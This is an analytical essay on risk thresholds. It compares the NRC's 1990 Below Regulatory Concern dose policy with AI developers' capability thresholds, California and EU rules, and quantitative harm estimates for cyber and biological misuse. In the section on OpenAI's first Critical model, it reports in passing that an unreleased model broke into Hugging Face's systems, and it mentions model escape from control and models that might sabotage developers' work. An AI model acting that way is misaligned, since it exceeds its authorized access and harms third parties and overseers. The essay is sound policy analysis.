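In July 1990 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a general de minimis policy called Below Regulatory Concern. The commission wanted a consistent way to decide when slightly radioactive material could leave its control. This material included waste sent to ordinary landfills, land around closed plants, recycled equipment and consumer products such as smoke detectors.

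The policy, published in the Federal Register (1990), limited both individual and collective doses. The average dose in the most exposed group had to be below 10 millirem (0.1 millisievert) a year, or temporarily 1 millirem if the material would be widely distributed, as consumer products are. The total dose to everyone exposed had to be below 1,000 person-rem a year, which is what a million people would receive at 1 millirem each. A practice that exceeded these limits could still be exempted, but only after a fuller analysis.

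The NRC assumed that risk is proportional to dose, with 5 fatal cancers for every 10,000 person-rem. On that assumption, a dose of 10 millirem a year carries an annual risk of fatal cancer of 1 in 200,000 and a lifetime risk of about 1 in 2,900, which is about 350 times the FDA's one in a million. A practice at the collective limit would cause one death every two years.

The NRC relied mainly on the effort rule, arguing that its staff and the companies it regulated could do more good by working on larger risks. It did not claim that such doses were harmless. It also argued that people already accept similar doses without concern. Someone who moves from Washington to Denver receives an extra 60 to 70 millirem a year from natural sources, and a return flight across the country adds about 5 millirem. This comparison is weaker than the argument about effort, because people who move to Denver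 usually want to live there, while a landfill's neighbours may gain nothing from its radioactive waste.

In its policy, the NRC anticipated several of the philosophers' objections. It set a collective limit, which was a threshold on total risk, and promised to define each practice broadly and to stop companies from diluting or dividing material to get under the limits. But the policy still allowed a form of the zero rule. Analysts could leave anyone who received less than 0.1 millirem a year out of the collective total, because the NRC thought that including such small doses would make the estimates look more certain than they were. If 250 million Americans had each received 0.09 millirem a year from some product, an analyst could have entered a collective dose of zero, although the true total would have been 22,500 person-rem a year, or about 11 deaths a year by the NRC's own estimate of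 risk.

Commissioner James Curtiss supported the policy but thought the collective limit was too high. He wrote that fifteen exemptions at that level would cause 5 to 10 harmful health effects a year. He wanted a limit of 100 person-rem, in line with most international bodies. Chairman Kenneth Carr replied that the public had already accepted larger totals, such as 8,600 person-rem a year from thorium in gas lantern mantles.

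Curtiss also objected that the NRC refused to consider whether a practice brought enough benefit to justify its risk. The majority thought society, not a safety regulator, should make such judgements, though it said it might exclude products meant for children. Adler's arguments support Curtiss on this point. The policy would have treated a smoke detector and a useless trinket alike if they exposed people to the same dose.

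The policy quickly met opposition. Geer's *Below Regulatory Concern*, a 1991 law-review note, reports that it could have allowed up to 30 per cent of the radioactive waste from commercial nuclear power plants to go to landfills. Five states banned the practice, and the campaign group Public Citizen sued with 28 other groups and the state of Maine. Before the NRC settled the final version, an EPA official had called the proposed exposure levels "totally inappropriate". Thomas Cochran, a scientist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, criticised the policy in *Definitely Not Below Regulatory Concern*.

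Many of the objections concerned who would decide. The NRC intended its exemptions to override stricter state rules, and in September the NRC (1990) gave Congress its views on two bills that would have let states regulate the waste anyway. From the start, Curtiss had found it incongruous to call a risk too small for the NRC to worry about and then insist on telling the states how to handle it.

The NRC suspended the policy in July 1991 and tried to negotiate a consensus, but gave up in December because it could not get all the affected groups to take part. Congress revoked the policy in 1992, and the NRC (1993) formally withdrew it the following August. The NRC kept its older power to exempt materials case by case, so small exemptions could continue without a general threshold.

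In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed to drop its rule that companies must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", while keeping its existing dose limits. A presidential order had told it to consider fixed limits, but according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the NRC concluded that the science does not currently support a dose below which radiation counts as categorically safe. Under the proposal, companies could argue that a further precaution for workers already below the legal limit costs too much. The American Institute of Physics reports that the proposal gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable maximum. Using the NRC's 1990 estimate of risk, that is about $10 million for each fatal cancer prevented. Because the maximum is set per unit of harm prevented, a company can't avoid paying for a precaution by spreading the same dose over more people.

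## Where AI developers and laws draw the line now

No regulator has set a threshold for AI developers equivalent to the NRC's 10 millirem a year. Developers write their own thresholds, and the main laws on frontier AI, in California and the European Union, leave most of the wording to developers. Nearly all of these thresholds describe something a model can do, and a developer whose model crosses one has to add safeguards or stop. Developers have written much less about what they do with results below the thresholds.

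### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. High capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that has them. Critical capabilities present a "meaningful risk" of a new kind of threat, so OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development.

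In biology, a model reaches High if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices trying to make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures this help against what novices could do with the tools of 2021. A model reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can produce a biological threat from start to finish without human help once connected to laboratory equipment.

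OpenAI does not define "significantly" or "meaningful". It runs automated tests and sets an "indicative threshold" for each, a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. If no score crosses its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and "recommend no further action". If the group wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts. The indicative thresholds are screening levels, much like those used for chemicals. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision and can do so without the group, but the board can reverse it.

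OpenAI also excludes some risks from its framework before any testing. It counts a harm as severe only if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. For OpenAI to track a risk closely, the risk must also be plausible, measurable, impossible to realize without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it did not meet these criteria. The company still addresses persuasion and other lesser harms under different policies.

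The framework also had "low" and "medium" levels until 2025, when OpenAI dropped them because they "were not operationally involved" in its work under the framework.

OpenAI (2026) reintroduced a lowest level in May 2026, in a separate document on how it meets its legal obligations. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts several risks into three tiers. Tier 1 for biological and similar weapons includes models that give "minimal advantage" over public information or a search engine, but also models that give "minor uplift" or lower barriers for experts. One of its examples is step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. Tier 1 for cyberattacks extends further, from help that anyone could find online to "material technical assistance" in active operations, including campaigns against several organizations. A Tier 1 rating therefore doesn't show that a model's contribution is de minimis.

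The *Preparedness Framework* uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and does not specify who bears the burden of proof. According to the governance framework, OpenAI has sometimes put the burden on itself by treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

### The first Critical model

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By 1 September it had decided that Astra met the definition of critical. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than its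 predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When experts set Astra to work on a well-protected browser and operating system, it found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. One of these ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a file.

For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only some training, for two weeks. It attributes the pause to a separate incident, in which another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It held back a large training run until 28 August and continued smaller work under stricter controls.

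OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting it. Two weeks later, OpenAI judged Astra by the 2025 definition.

The threshold led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release, and to plan to give only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities at first. But OpenAI decides for itself what counts as halting and when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In tests where people tried to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also has other defences, including automated filters, for requests the model doesn't refuse. The framework doesn't specify how much risk may remain, so an outsider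 can't tell whether a refusal rate of 80 per cent would have been too low.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later in September, proposes a stricter requirement, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI describes full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration and is still working on a framework for them.

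### Anthropic's strong arguments

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect in July, sets capability thresholds and pairs each with Anthropic's own plan and a recommendation for the whole industry. It uses the word "significantly" to mark the smallest effect that counts. A model crosses the lower of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. Anthropic then recommends that the developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the model or stealing it.

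This puts the burden of proof on the developer, but only in the recommendations, which Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own. In earlier versions, Anthropic committed to keeping the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development and the world could be less safe.

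Anthropic's promises that hold regardless of what competitors do are more modest. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company will keep at least its existing protections for models that cross the chemical and biological thresholds, including filters on dangerous requests, controls on who has access, and security measures. For models that might sabotage their developer's work, it promises to describe their capabilities and how it monitors them.

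Anthropic has rewritten two of its thresholds in more detail this year. In May, it revised the higher weapons threshold to better match the threat it is worried about. A model now crosses this threshold if it can substitute for the scarce experts whose absence is the main barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The test is whether a well-resourced team, perhaps with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs, could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

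A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automation. Anthropic measures the doubling against both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help.

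Doubling the pace of progress is a higher bar than it may seem. In Anthropic's example, better algorithms and more computing power together multiply a model's effective scale by 9 in a normal year. At double the pace, they would multiply it by 81. If AI sped progress up to one and a half times the normal pace, the factor would be 27, three times the normal figure, but the model would still not cross the threshold on this ground. Anthropic concedes that adding earlier thresholds with less demanding responses may make sense.

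OpenAI already has an earlier threshold for self-improvement, called High. A model reaches it if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Reaching High triggers only security controls. OpenAI's next level, Critical, is less sensitive than Anthropic's threshold. A model reaches Critical if it is a superhuman researcher or if it causes progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months.

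*Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi on the report Anthropic published in August 2026, notes that the report's threshold definitions have gone from simple statements to more specific ones. The added detail makes it harder to argue afterwards about what a threshold meant. It also makes the threshold harder to reach, because a model has to meet each new condition. The blogger welcomes the report's coverage of both absolute and marginal risk but finds it odd that Anthropic still excludes cyberattacks from its core threats.

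Anthropic has no fixed procedure for results below its thresholds. Its Risk Reports are meant to assess the overall level of risk and whether the benefits justify it, so they can include smaller risks. For example, the August report raised the company's rating of catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

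### An early warning at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind calls its triggers Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework defines them as capability levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company takes no precautions. The definitions of several levels refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale". This wording is closer to a risk threshold than OpenAI's because expected harm depends on likelihood as well as severity, but Google DeepMind attaches no number to it.

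The company also sets a lower "alert threshold" for its early-warning tests. A model that crosses it might reach the Critical Capability Level before the next round of testing. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025 without reaching the level itself, and Google DeepMind responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards.

With an alert threshold, a company responds to some results that fall short of the main trigger. The threshold provides a safety margin, and the size of that margin depends on how fast models improve and how often the company tests them. If scores rise by 5 points a month and the company tests every three months, the alert threshold has to be at least 15 points below the critical level. A model that scores below the alert threshold is probably some months away from the critical level, but it isn't necessarily harmless.

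### California's law and the European code

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. The law doesn't set those thresholds. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

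OpenAI's governance framework uses nearly the same definition as California law, but it mentions only deaths, while the law also counts serious injuries. These thresholds are far lower than those in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, where severe harm starts at thousands of victims. A cyberattack that killed 500 people would be catastrophic under California law but not severe under the *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic uses a third definition, which covers only the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence. It addresses California's definition in separate documents.

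The law does not state how likely such an incident must be for the risk to count as "material". HSE's criterion for major industrial accidents also starts at 50 deaths, but it includes a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. Because the law gives no frequency, one developer could treat a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe as immaterial while another treated a 1-in-100,000 chance as material, and both could cite the law's wording in support.

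The single-incident rule also excludes harms that accumulate across separate incidents. If criminals used a model to steal $2,000 from each of a million people in separate frauds, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single incident would come near $1 billion.

SB 53 contains one de minimis exemption. A risk isn't catastrophic if it comes from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exemption is based on marginal risk, but it could exempt too much because a novice may be unable to find and assemble scattered public facts alone.

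The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closer to requiring a decision about acceptable risk. Signatories must define measurable tiers for each serious risk, mainly in terms of capabilities, and include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They choose what risk to accept, but they must explain why their tiers lead to acceptable risk, leave a safety margin, and go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable.

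Under its governance framework, OpenAI documents why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. If the risks exceed an acceptable level, OpenAI does not release the model without further safeguards. The framework does not define "acceptable" numerically.

The code also has a provision for changes too small to matter. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update its report on each of its most capable models. It skips the update if the model's capabilities have not "materially changed", if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the code, or if a more capable model is due within a month. These exemptions save work on minor revisions, but they apply to the difference between models, so small changes can add up unnoticed (the "boiling frog" problem) unless the developer compares its latest model with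 a fixed point.

Developers define their capability thresholds against fixed points, such as 2021 tools for OpenAI and 2023 models for Anthropic, but the safeguards those thresholds trigger are more flexible. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. To do so, it must confirm that this has happened, find that relaxing them does not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the competitor.

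### The case for starting from risk

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues published the first full argument for borrowing risk thresholds from other industries. They pointed out that companies mostly asked whether a capability could possibly cause large-scale harm, without asking how likely that was. This could make the companies' thresholds too strict, because criminals might never get access to the model or society might strengthen its defences. A risk threshold would state, for example, that the chance of criminals using a model to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

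A risk threshold is based on harm itself, while a capability may turn out to be harmless. It also lets a company compare different kinds of danger. If the same number of expected deaths triggers action for cyberattacks and for biological weapons, the company is less likely to spend heavily on the smaller danger, although Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone could provide this benefit. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder to decide, after an expensive training run, that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. Because a risk threshold leaves the choice of safeguards open, regulators don't have to prescribe methods that will soon be out of date.

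The main objection is that nobody can estimate the risks of AI reliably. A general-purpose model could cause harm in too many ways for anyone to list them all. A firm limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, so they may be tempted to adjust the estimate instead of the threshold. Someone also has to decide how much harm a given benefit can justify and how to treat uncertainty about both.

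Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds indirectly. A company would choose a risk threshold, work out how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and use the result to help set its capability thresholds. It would then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. American nuclear regulators do something similar when they use general safety goals to judge whether plants need new requirements. Risk estimates could also inform individual decisions, but until the estimates improve, neither they nor the risk thresholds should settle a decision on their own. Companies should experiment in the meantime, though regulators would ultimately have the most legitimate claim to set the limits.

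This is sound advice as long as the estimates are poor. A company that relies on a bad estimate may release a dangerous model, but if it only uses the estimate to check a capability threshold, it may at least notice that the threshold makes no sense. Still, "inform" is a weak instruction, because a company can follow it by commissioning an estimate and changing none of its thresholds.

Koessler and colleagues also describe how a company could combine two risk thresholds to make three bands like HSE's. In their version, the lower threshold would be a true de minimis threshold, because a risk below it would need no further safety measures.

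Developers and lawmakers have since adopted parts of the proposal. The EU code allows companies to include risk estimates in their tiers. OpenAI says it now estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from biological and similar weapons, and from loss of control, but its published tiers contain no probabilities. California's law defines severity with a number but describes likelihood only as "material".

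In December 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries, such as aviation, where engineers have long records of failures to work from. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and one of the most common gaps was the lack of a quantitative risk tolerance. A company could score better on that criterion by inventing a precise figure, without necessarily being safer.

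### Do the lines bind?

In the Astra case, a developer acted on its own test results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examines what happens when outsiders find the problem. Its researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could be a credible safety hazard by the standards of the companies' own frameworks.

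The researchers then found that 179 findings met their predefined criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86 per cent, they found no publicly documented response from the company that was specific and proportionate. To count, a response had to be something like a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to link it explicitly to the finding. The study found that governments had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in policy to some extent, but only one case involved binding action.

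The 86 per cent may include problems that companies fixed. A company might fix a fault quietly, or in its next model without crediting whoever reported it, and the study would record no response. Companies may also have security reasons for keeping some fixes secret. But even if they had silently dealt with half of the 154 findings, 77 significant ones would remain.

A company may also have looked at a finding and reasonably decided it was too small to matter. Outsiders can't tell this from neglect unless the company records its decision. When OSHA chose not to set an exposure limit for cottonseed dust, it had to publish its reasons, and people could dispute them. The Belfer Center researchers compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up.

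A company can also judge correctly which side of a threshold its model is on and still fail to apply a safeguard that the threshold calls for. In the August Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in the filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web reports that 133 million contractor chats ran without the filters over eleven months, and it considers this the most serious matter in the document. Anthropic's policy allows exemptions from the filters for trusted users, so missing filters are not automatically a breach. The gap came to light because Anthropic publishes reports on more than test scores.

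### Triggers without a floor

None of these frameworks contains a general de minimis line for dangerous capability findings. OpenAI's indicative thresholds come closest, because a model that stays below them may need no further action. But they are screening levels for particular tests, and OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what it can do. The exemptions in California and Europe are narrower still. California's covers information that people can already get elsewhere, and Europe's covers changes that are small compared with an earlier model.

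OpenAI's framework gives readers no standard for telling a trivial result from one just below a threshold. If one model helps novices no more than a search engine does and another falls just short of OpenAI's High level, a developer can accurately report that neither reached High, even though only the second result is a reason to prepare safeguards. OpenAI does promise to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold. It also promises to publish test results for major releases, subject to redactions, so readers may see both scores.

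When crossing the threshold means building expensive safeguards or delaying a release, a developer also has a reason to stop testing early or to interpret a borderline result favourably. A company that tests its model thoroughly may have to delay a release that a careless company could make on time after getting a low score. This incentive weakens once a company has built the safeguards for a given level, because it can place the next model there with little extra work or expense. It is strongest when a model first approaches a new threshold, which is also when people know least about what the model can do.

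Adding a lower line would not remove this incentive, and it could create a second score to aim for. It would help only if developers had to show that a result was trivial before setting it aside, and keep a public list of what they had set aside and why. Evaluators could then retest those findings when a stronger model appeared, and anyone could check whether small results had added up to a large one.

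## From a capability score to an amount of harm

Developers who want to dismiss a test result as trivial have to show how little harm it implies. For a carcinogen, toxicologists can do this with a dose-response curve, though they may have to extend it in a straight line to doses far below those they tested. Nobody has such a curve for AI models. When Mythos Preview completed 22 steps of a simulated attack and the next best model completed 16, nobody could tell from the difference how many more companies criminals would break into. The amount of harm depends on who attacks, how often they succeed, how much damage they do and what stops them.

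### Attempts, success, damage and exposure

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to fill the gap. Researchers define specific attacks, estimate how often each would happen and succeed without AI, and then estimate how a model with given test scores would change those numbers. Anterola and colleagues applied this method in July 2026 to propose minimum thresholds that every developer could share. For each kind of attack, they use the formula

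expected harm per year = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm each success causes, in dollars or deaths. The harm a model adds is the total harm with the model minus the total harm without it.

The multiplier s represents exposure, which depends on safeguards. It is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's ordinary online service, and lower if the developer vets users. It is higher if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because people can then copy the model and remove its safety training.

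A capability test is mainly evidence about P. If an attack has several stages that must all succeed, P is the product of their chances of success, so five stages at 80 per cent each give only 33 per cent. If an attacker can try several routes, P is higher than for any one of them. Two independent routes that each work 10 per cent of the time give a 19 per cent chance that at least one works.

No test of a model measures N or h. A model that doubled the success rate of an attack nobody wants to carry out would add no harm. A model could also do great harm without changing P, by persuading many more people to try an attack.

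### A minimum threshold for cyberattacks

Cybercrime is the easiest case, because it happens constantly and leaves records. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that it costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten kinds of attack and estimate what a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add to each if it were open to the public. For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, 10 per cent more with it, a 60 per cent success rate for the extra attempts and $4 million of damage per success:

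50,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

The 60 per cent comes from a later evaluation than April's, in which Mythos Preview completed the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. Across all ten kinds of attack, the added harm comes to $67.9 billion a year.

Most of that total has little to do with the test. By the paper's estimate, a model that never completed the simulation would still add about $49.9 billion, nearly all of it from phishing, simple malware and other crimes that need little skill. The simulation result accounts for only $18 billion, and that figure assumes the model would succeed against real companies as often as it did in the simulation. When Anterola and colleagues multiplied estimates for each stage of a real attack, they got a success rate of 8.4 per cent, about a seventh of the simulated one. They leave the discrepancy unresolved.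 At 8.4 per cent, the $18 billion would fall to about $2.5 billion.

Other simplifications bias the total in both directions. The calculation counts only extra attacks, so it leaves out any help that existing criminals get. If a model raised the success rate of today's phishing attempts from 10 to 12 per cent, that would add $16 billion. The calculation also omits AI's help to defenders. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the added low-skill crime, the total would fall to about $30.7 billion.

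The estimate varies enormously with how the developer releases the model:

| Release | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Published weights | $135.8 billion |
| Open to the public | $67.9 billion |
| Open to the public, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion |
| Inside the company only | under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare their annual totals with $1 billion, the property-damage figure in California's definition of catastrophic risk, although the law applies that figure to a single incident. To get below it, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access, which would be difficult. Suppose vetting let in 5 per cent of would-be attackers and monitoring missed 20 per cent of what they did. Exposure through approved access would be 1 per cent, but if model theft and insider misuse added another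 1 per cent, the total of 2 per cent would be too high.

The paper acknowledges that its exposure figures are guesses without sources, so the $0.32 billion for vetted users is a target for auditors to check, not a finding. Its firmest conclusion is that public access would add more than $1 billion a year in harm. Even with the lowest estimate of current cybercrime, public access would add $13.6 billion, so the conclusion would be wrong only if the guesses about extra attacks were more than ten times too high.

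The paper's proposed threshold is much simpler than this calculation. A developer must add safeguards if its model completes the whole 32-step simulation at a rate distinguishable from zero, using a fixed set-up, a fixed number of trials and a budget of 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The rule uses a confidence bound so that the result won't depend on one lucky attempt. But under the standard formula that the paper names, a single completion puts the lower bound above zero, so the result depends heavily on the number of trials. A model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time has an 18 per cent chance of crossing the threshold in ten trials and an 87 per cent chance in a hundred.

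GPT-5.5 (2 completions in 10) and Mythos Preview (6 in 10) would both have crossed the threshold. OpenAI had already classified GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards, while Anthropic had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview.

Anterola and colleagues write that this threshold would stand even if their dollar figures changed, because it marks the point at which models went from never completing the attack to sometimes completing it. So although they start from expected harm, they end up with a capability threshold and use the harm estimate to explain why it matters. Koessler and colleagues recommended combining the two in much the same way. Anterola and colleagues also sketch higher thresholds for models that find unknown software flaws by themselves and for models that break into well-defended systems. They report that one system of AI agents has already found 203 unknown flaws in open-source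 software, though this does not amount to breaking into a well-defended system.

### What is missing for biological weapons

The same formula applies to biological attacks, but Anterola and colleagues give no values for N or h and derive no working threshold. Experts can estimate each term, and their disagreements are informative, but sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for anyone to check those estimates against experience.

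The tests are also incomplete. A useful test would be hard enough to distinguish the best models, would have been checked across several companies, and would cover the whole process from planning to release. Anterola and colleagues found none that met all three conditions. Models already score near the maximum on some tests of knowledge, and few tests cover the later, practical stages.

Their proposed threshold would apply after experts had estimated how much a model helps at each stage. It might require the overall chance of success to double, with the gains concentrated at the stages that now stop most attackers. The reasoning is that better planning achieves little if the practical work remains very difficult. Better planning would then add little to the absolute chance of success, but it could still double that chance. Suppose planning succeeds 40 per cent of the time and everything after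 it succeeds once in 1,000, so the overall chance is 1 in 2,500. A model that raised planning to 80 per cent would double the overall chance to 1 in 1,250 without helping at any difficult stage. This doubling would not meet the proposed threshold, although better planning could not double the chance again, because planning can't succeed more than 100 per cent of the time.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, quantifies each step from capability to harm for one scenario, an epidemic started by an individual or a very small group. He supposes that a controlled trial finds AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to make a dangerous virus in a laboratory, and that AI can also help write satisfactory attack plans. He then estimates how many people would have the ability, how many of them would try, how many the authorities would stop, how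 often an attack would become an epidemic, and how many people would die.

He estimates that, without further safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90 per cent interval for the 14,000 figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work and gave a median of 8,000, with an interval almost as wide.

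An interval whose top is 250 times its bottom is too wide to set a precise limit, but it can still show whether a finding is trivial. Even the bottom of Righetti's interval is more than a thousand deaths a year. A finding is de minimis only if the top of its interval falls below the threshold, which will rarely happen with estimates this uncertain when an attack could kill millions.

### Five times the usual speed

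Automated AI research could make many dangers worse at once and has no single route to harm, so Anterola and colleagues don't use the formula for it. A model crosses their proposed threshold if it speeds up AI progress to at least five times the earlier trend for at least three months. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

Mythos Preview scored 16 points higher than a model Anthropic had released 134 days earlier, a rate of about 44 points a year. Anthropic's models had improved by about 16 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Progress was therefore about 2.7 times as fast as the earlier trend, well short of five times.

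The factor of five comes from OpenAI's Critical level. The paper shows that this factor can match Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace, because a year at double speed and three months at five times the speed both produce 12 extra months of progress. But the match holds only for those durations. A company that kept up four times the usual pace for a year would gain 36 extra months of progress without crossing the proposed threshold. The pace was already more than double the trend when Mythos Preview was released, although Anthropic measures over a year and also asks whether automation plausibly caused the change.

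This laxity is deliberate, because Anterola and colleagues wanted a minimum that all the leading companies had in effect already accepted. They acknowledge that faster progress could come from more computing power instead of automation, that the choice of benchmarks could affect the index, and that a company could lower its apparent speed by delaying a release. They also note that the measure lags, since a new model's score reflects research done before that model was available to help.

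### How much uplift matters

Some researchers avoid most of the formula by deciding how much a model must improve people's performance before the improvement counts. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under these thresholds, a model presents an intolerable risk if it raises the estimated chance of success at any relevant stage of an attack by at least 25 percentage points. The same figure applies to experts' ratings of how accurate or complete an attack plan is. For other measures, a model reaches the threshold if it takes novices at least halfway to expert performance and the gain is at least 10 points. If novices score 20 and experts 60, the threshold is 40.

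Raman and colleagues call these increases "substantial" and place them above a de minimis level they call "detectable". They don't want to penalize developers for building tests sensitive enough to pick up small effects, so they don't treat a detectable increase as intolerable in itself. But they also write that small increases "should not be merely ignored" and should prompt broader or deeper testing, so their lower level works as a screening level.

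A threshold in percentage points suits plan ratings better than the probabilities of rare events. Suppose a model raised an attack's chance of success from 0.1 to 20 per cent. The 19.9-point gain would fall below the 25-point threshold, but the attack would be 200 times as likely to succeed. With one attempt a year and 10,000 deaths per success, expected deaths would rise from 10 to 2,000 a year.

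Anthropic has used ratios instead. Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, which Anthropic considers the easiest alternative to an AI model. Other groups also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

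The control group averaged 25 per cent, people using Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42 per cent, and people using Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. From its threat analysis, it estimated that an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk, while 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable. Opus 4 was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic thought the result was too close to rule out dangerous uplift and released the model with stronger protections as a precaution.

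That was a cautious reading, and the ratio is sensitive to the control group's score. If the control group had averaged 22 per cent instead of 25, the ratio for Opus 4 would have been almost 2.9, and chance alone could produce such a difference in groups this small. No model could have reached the upper figure of 5, because with the control group at 25 per cent, a perfect score would have been an uplift of only 4 times. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if that means a gain of 80 percentage points.

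Opus 4 was just inside the acceptable range by Anthropic's ratio, but in the same trial it presented an intolerable risk under the Berkeley rule. It raised the average score by 38 points, well over the rule's threshold of 25. Sonnet 4 raised the score by 17.

Neither figure measures the chance of harm. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, so a plan that scored 63 per cent might have been no more likely to work than one that scored 25 per cent. Anthropic says written plans are a much weaker guide than real-world attempts, which also require materials, persistence and practical skill. It is unsure how uplift in a trial translates into real-world uplift, and uses a probabilistic model for its best estimates. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has suggested that developers try to agree on what "significant" uplift means.

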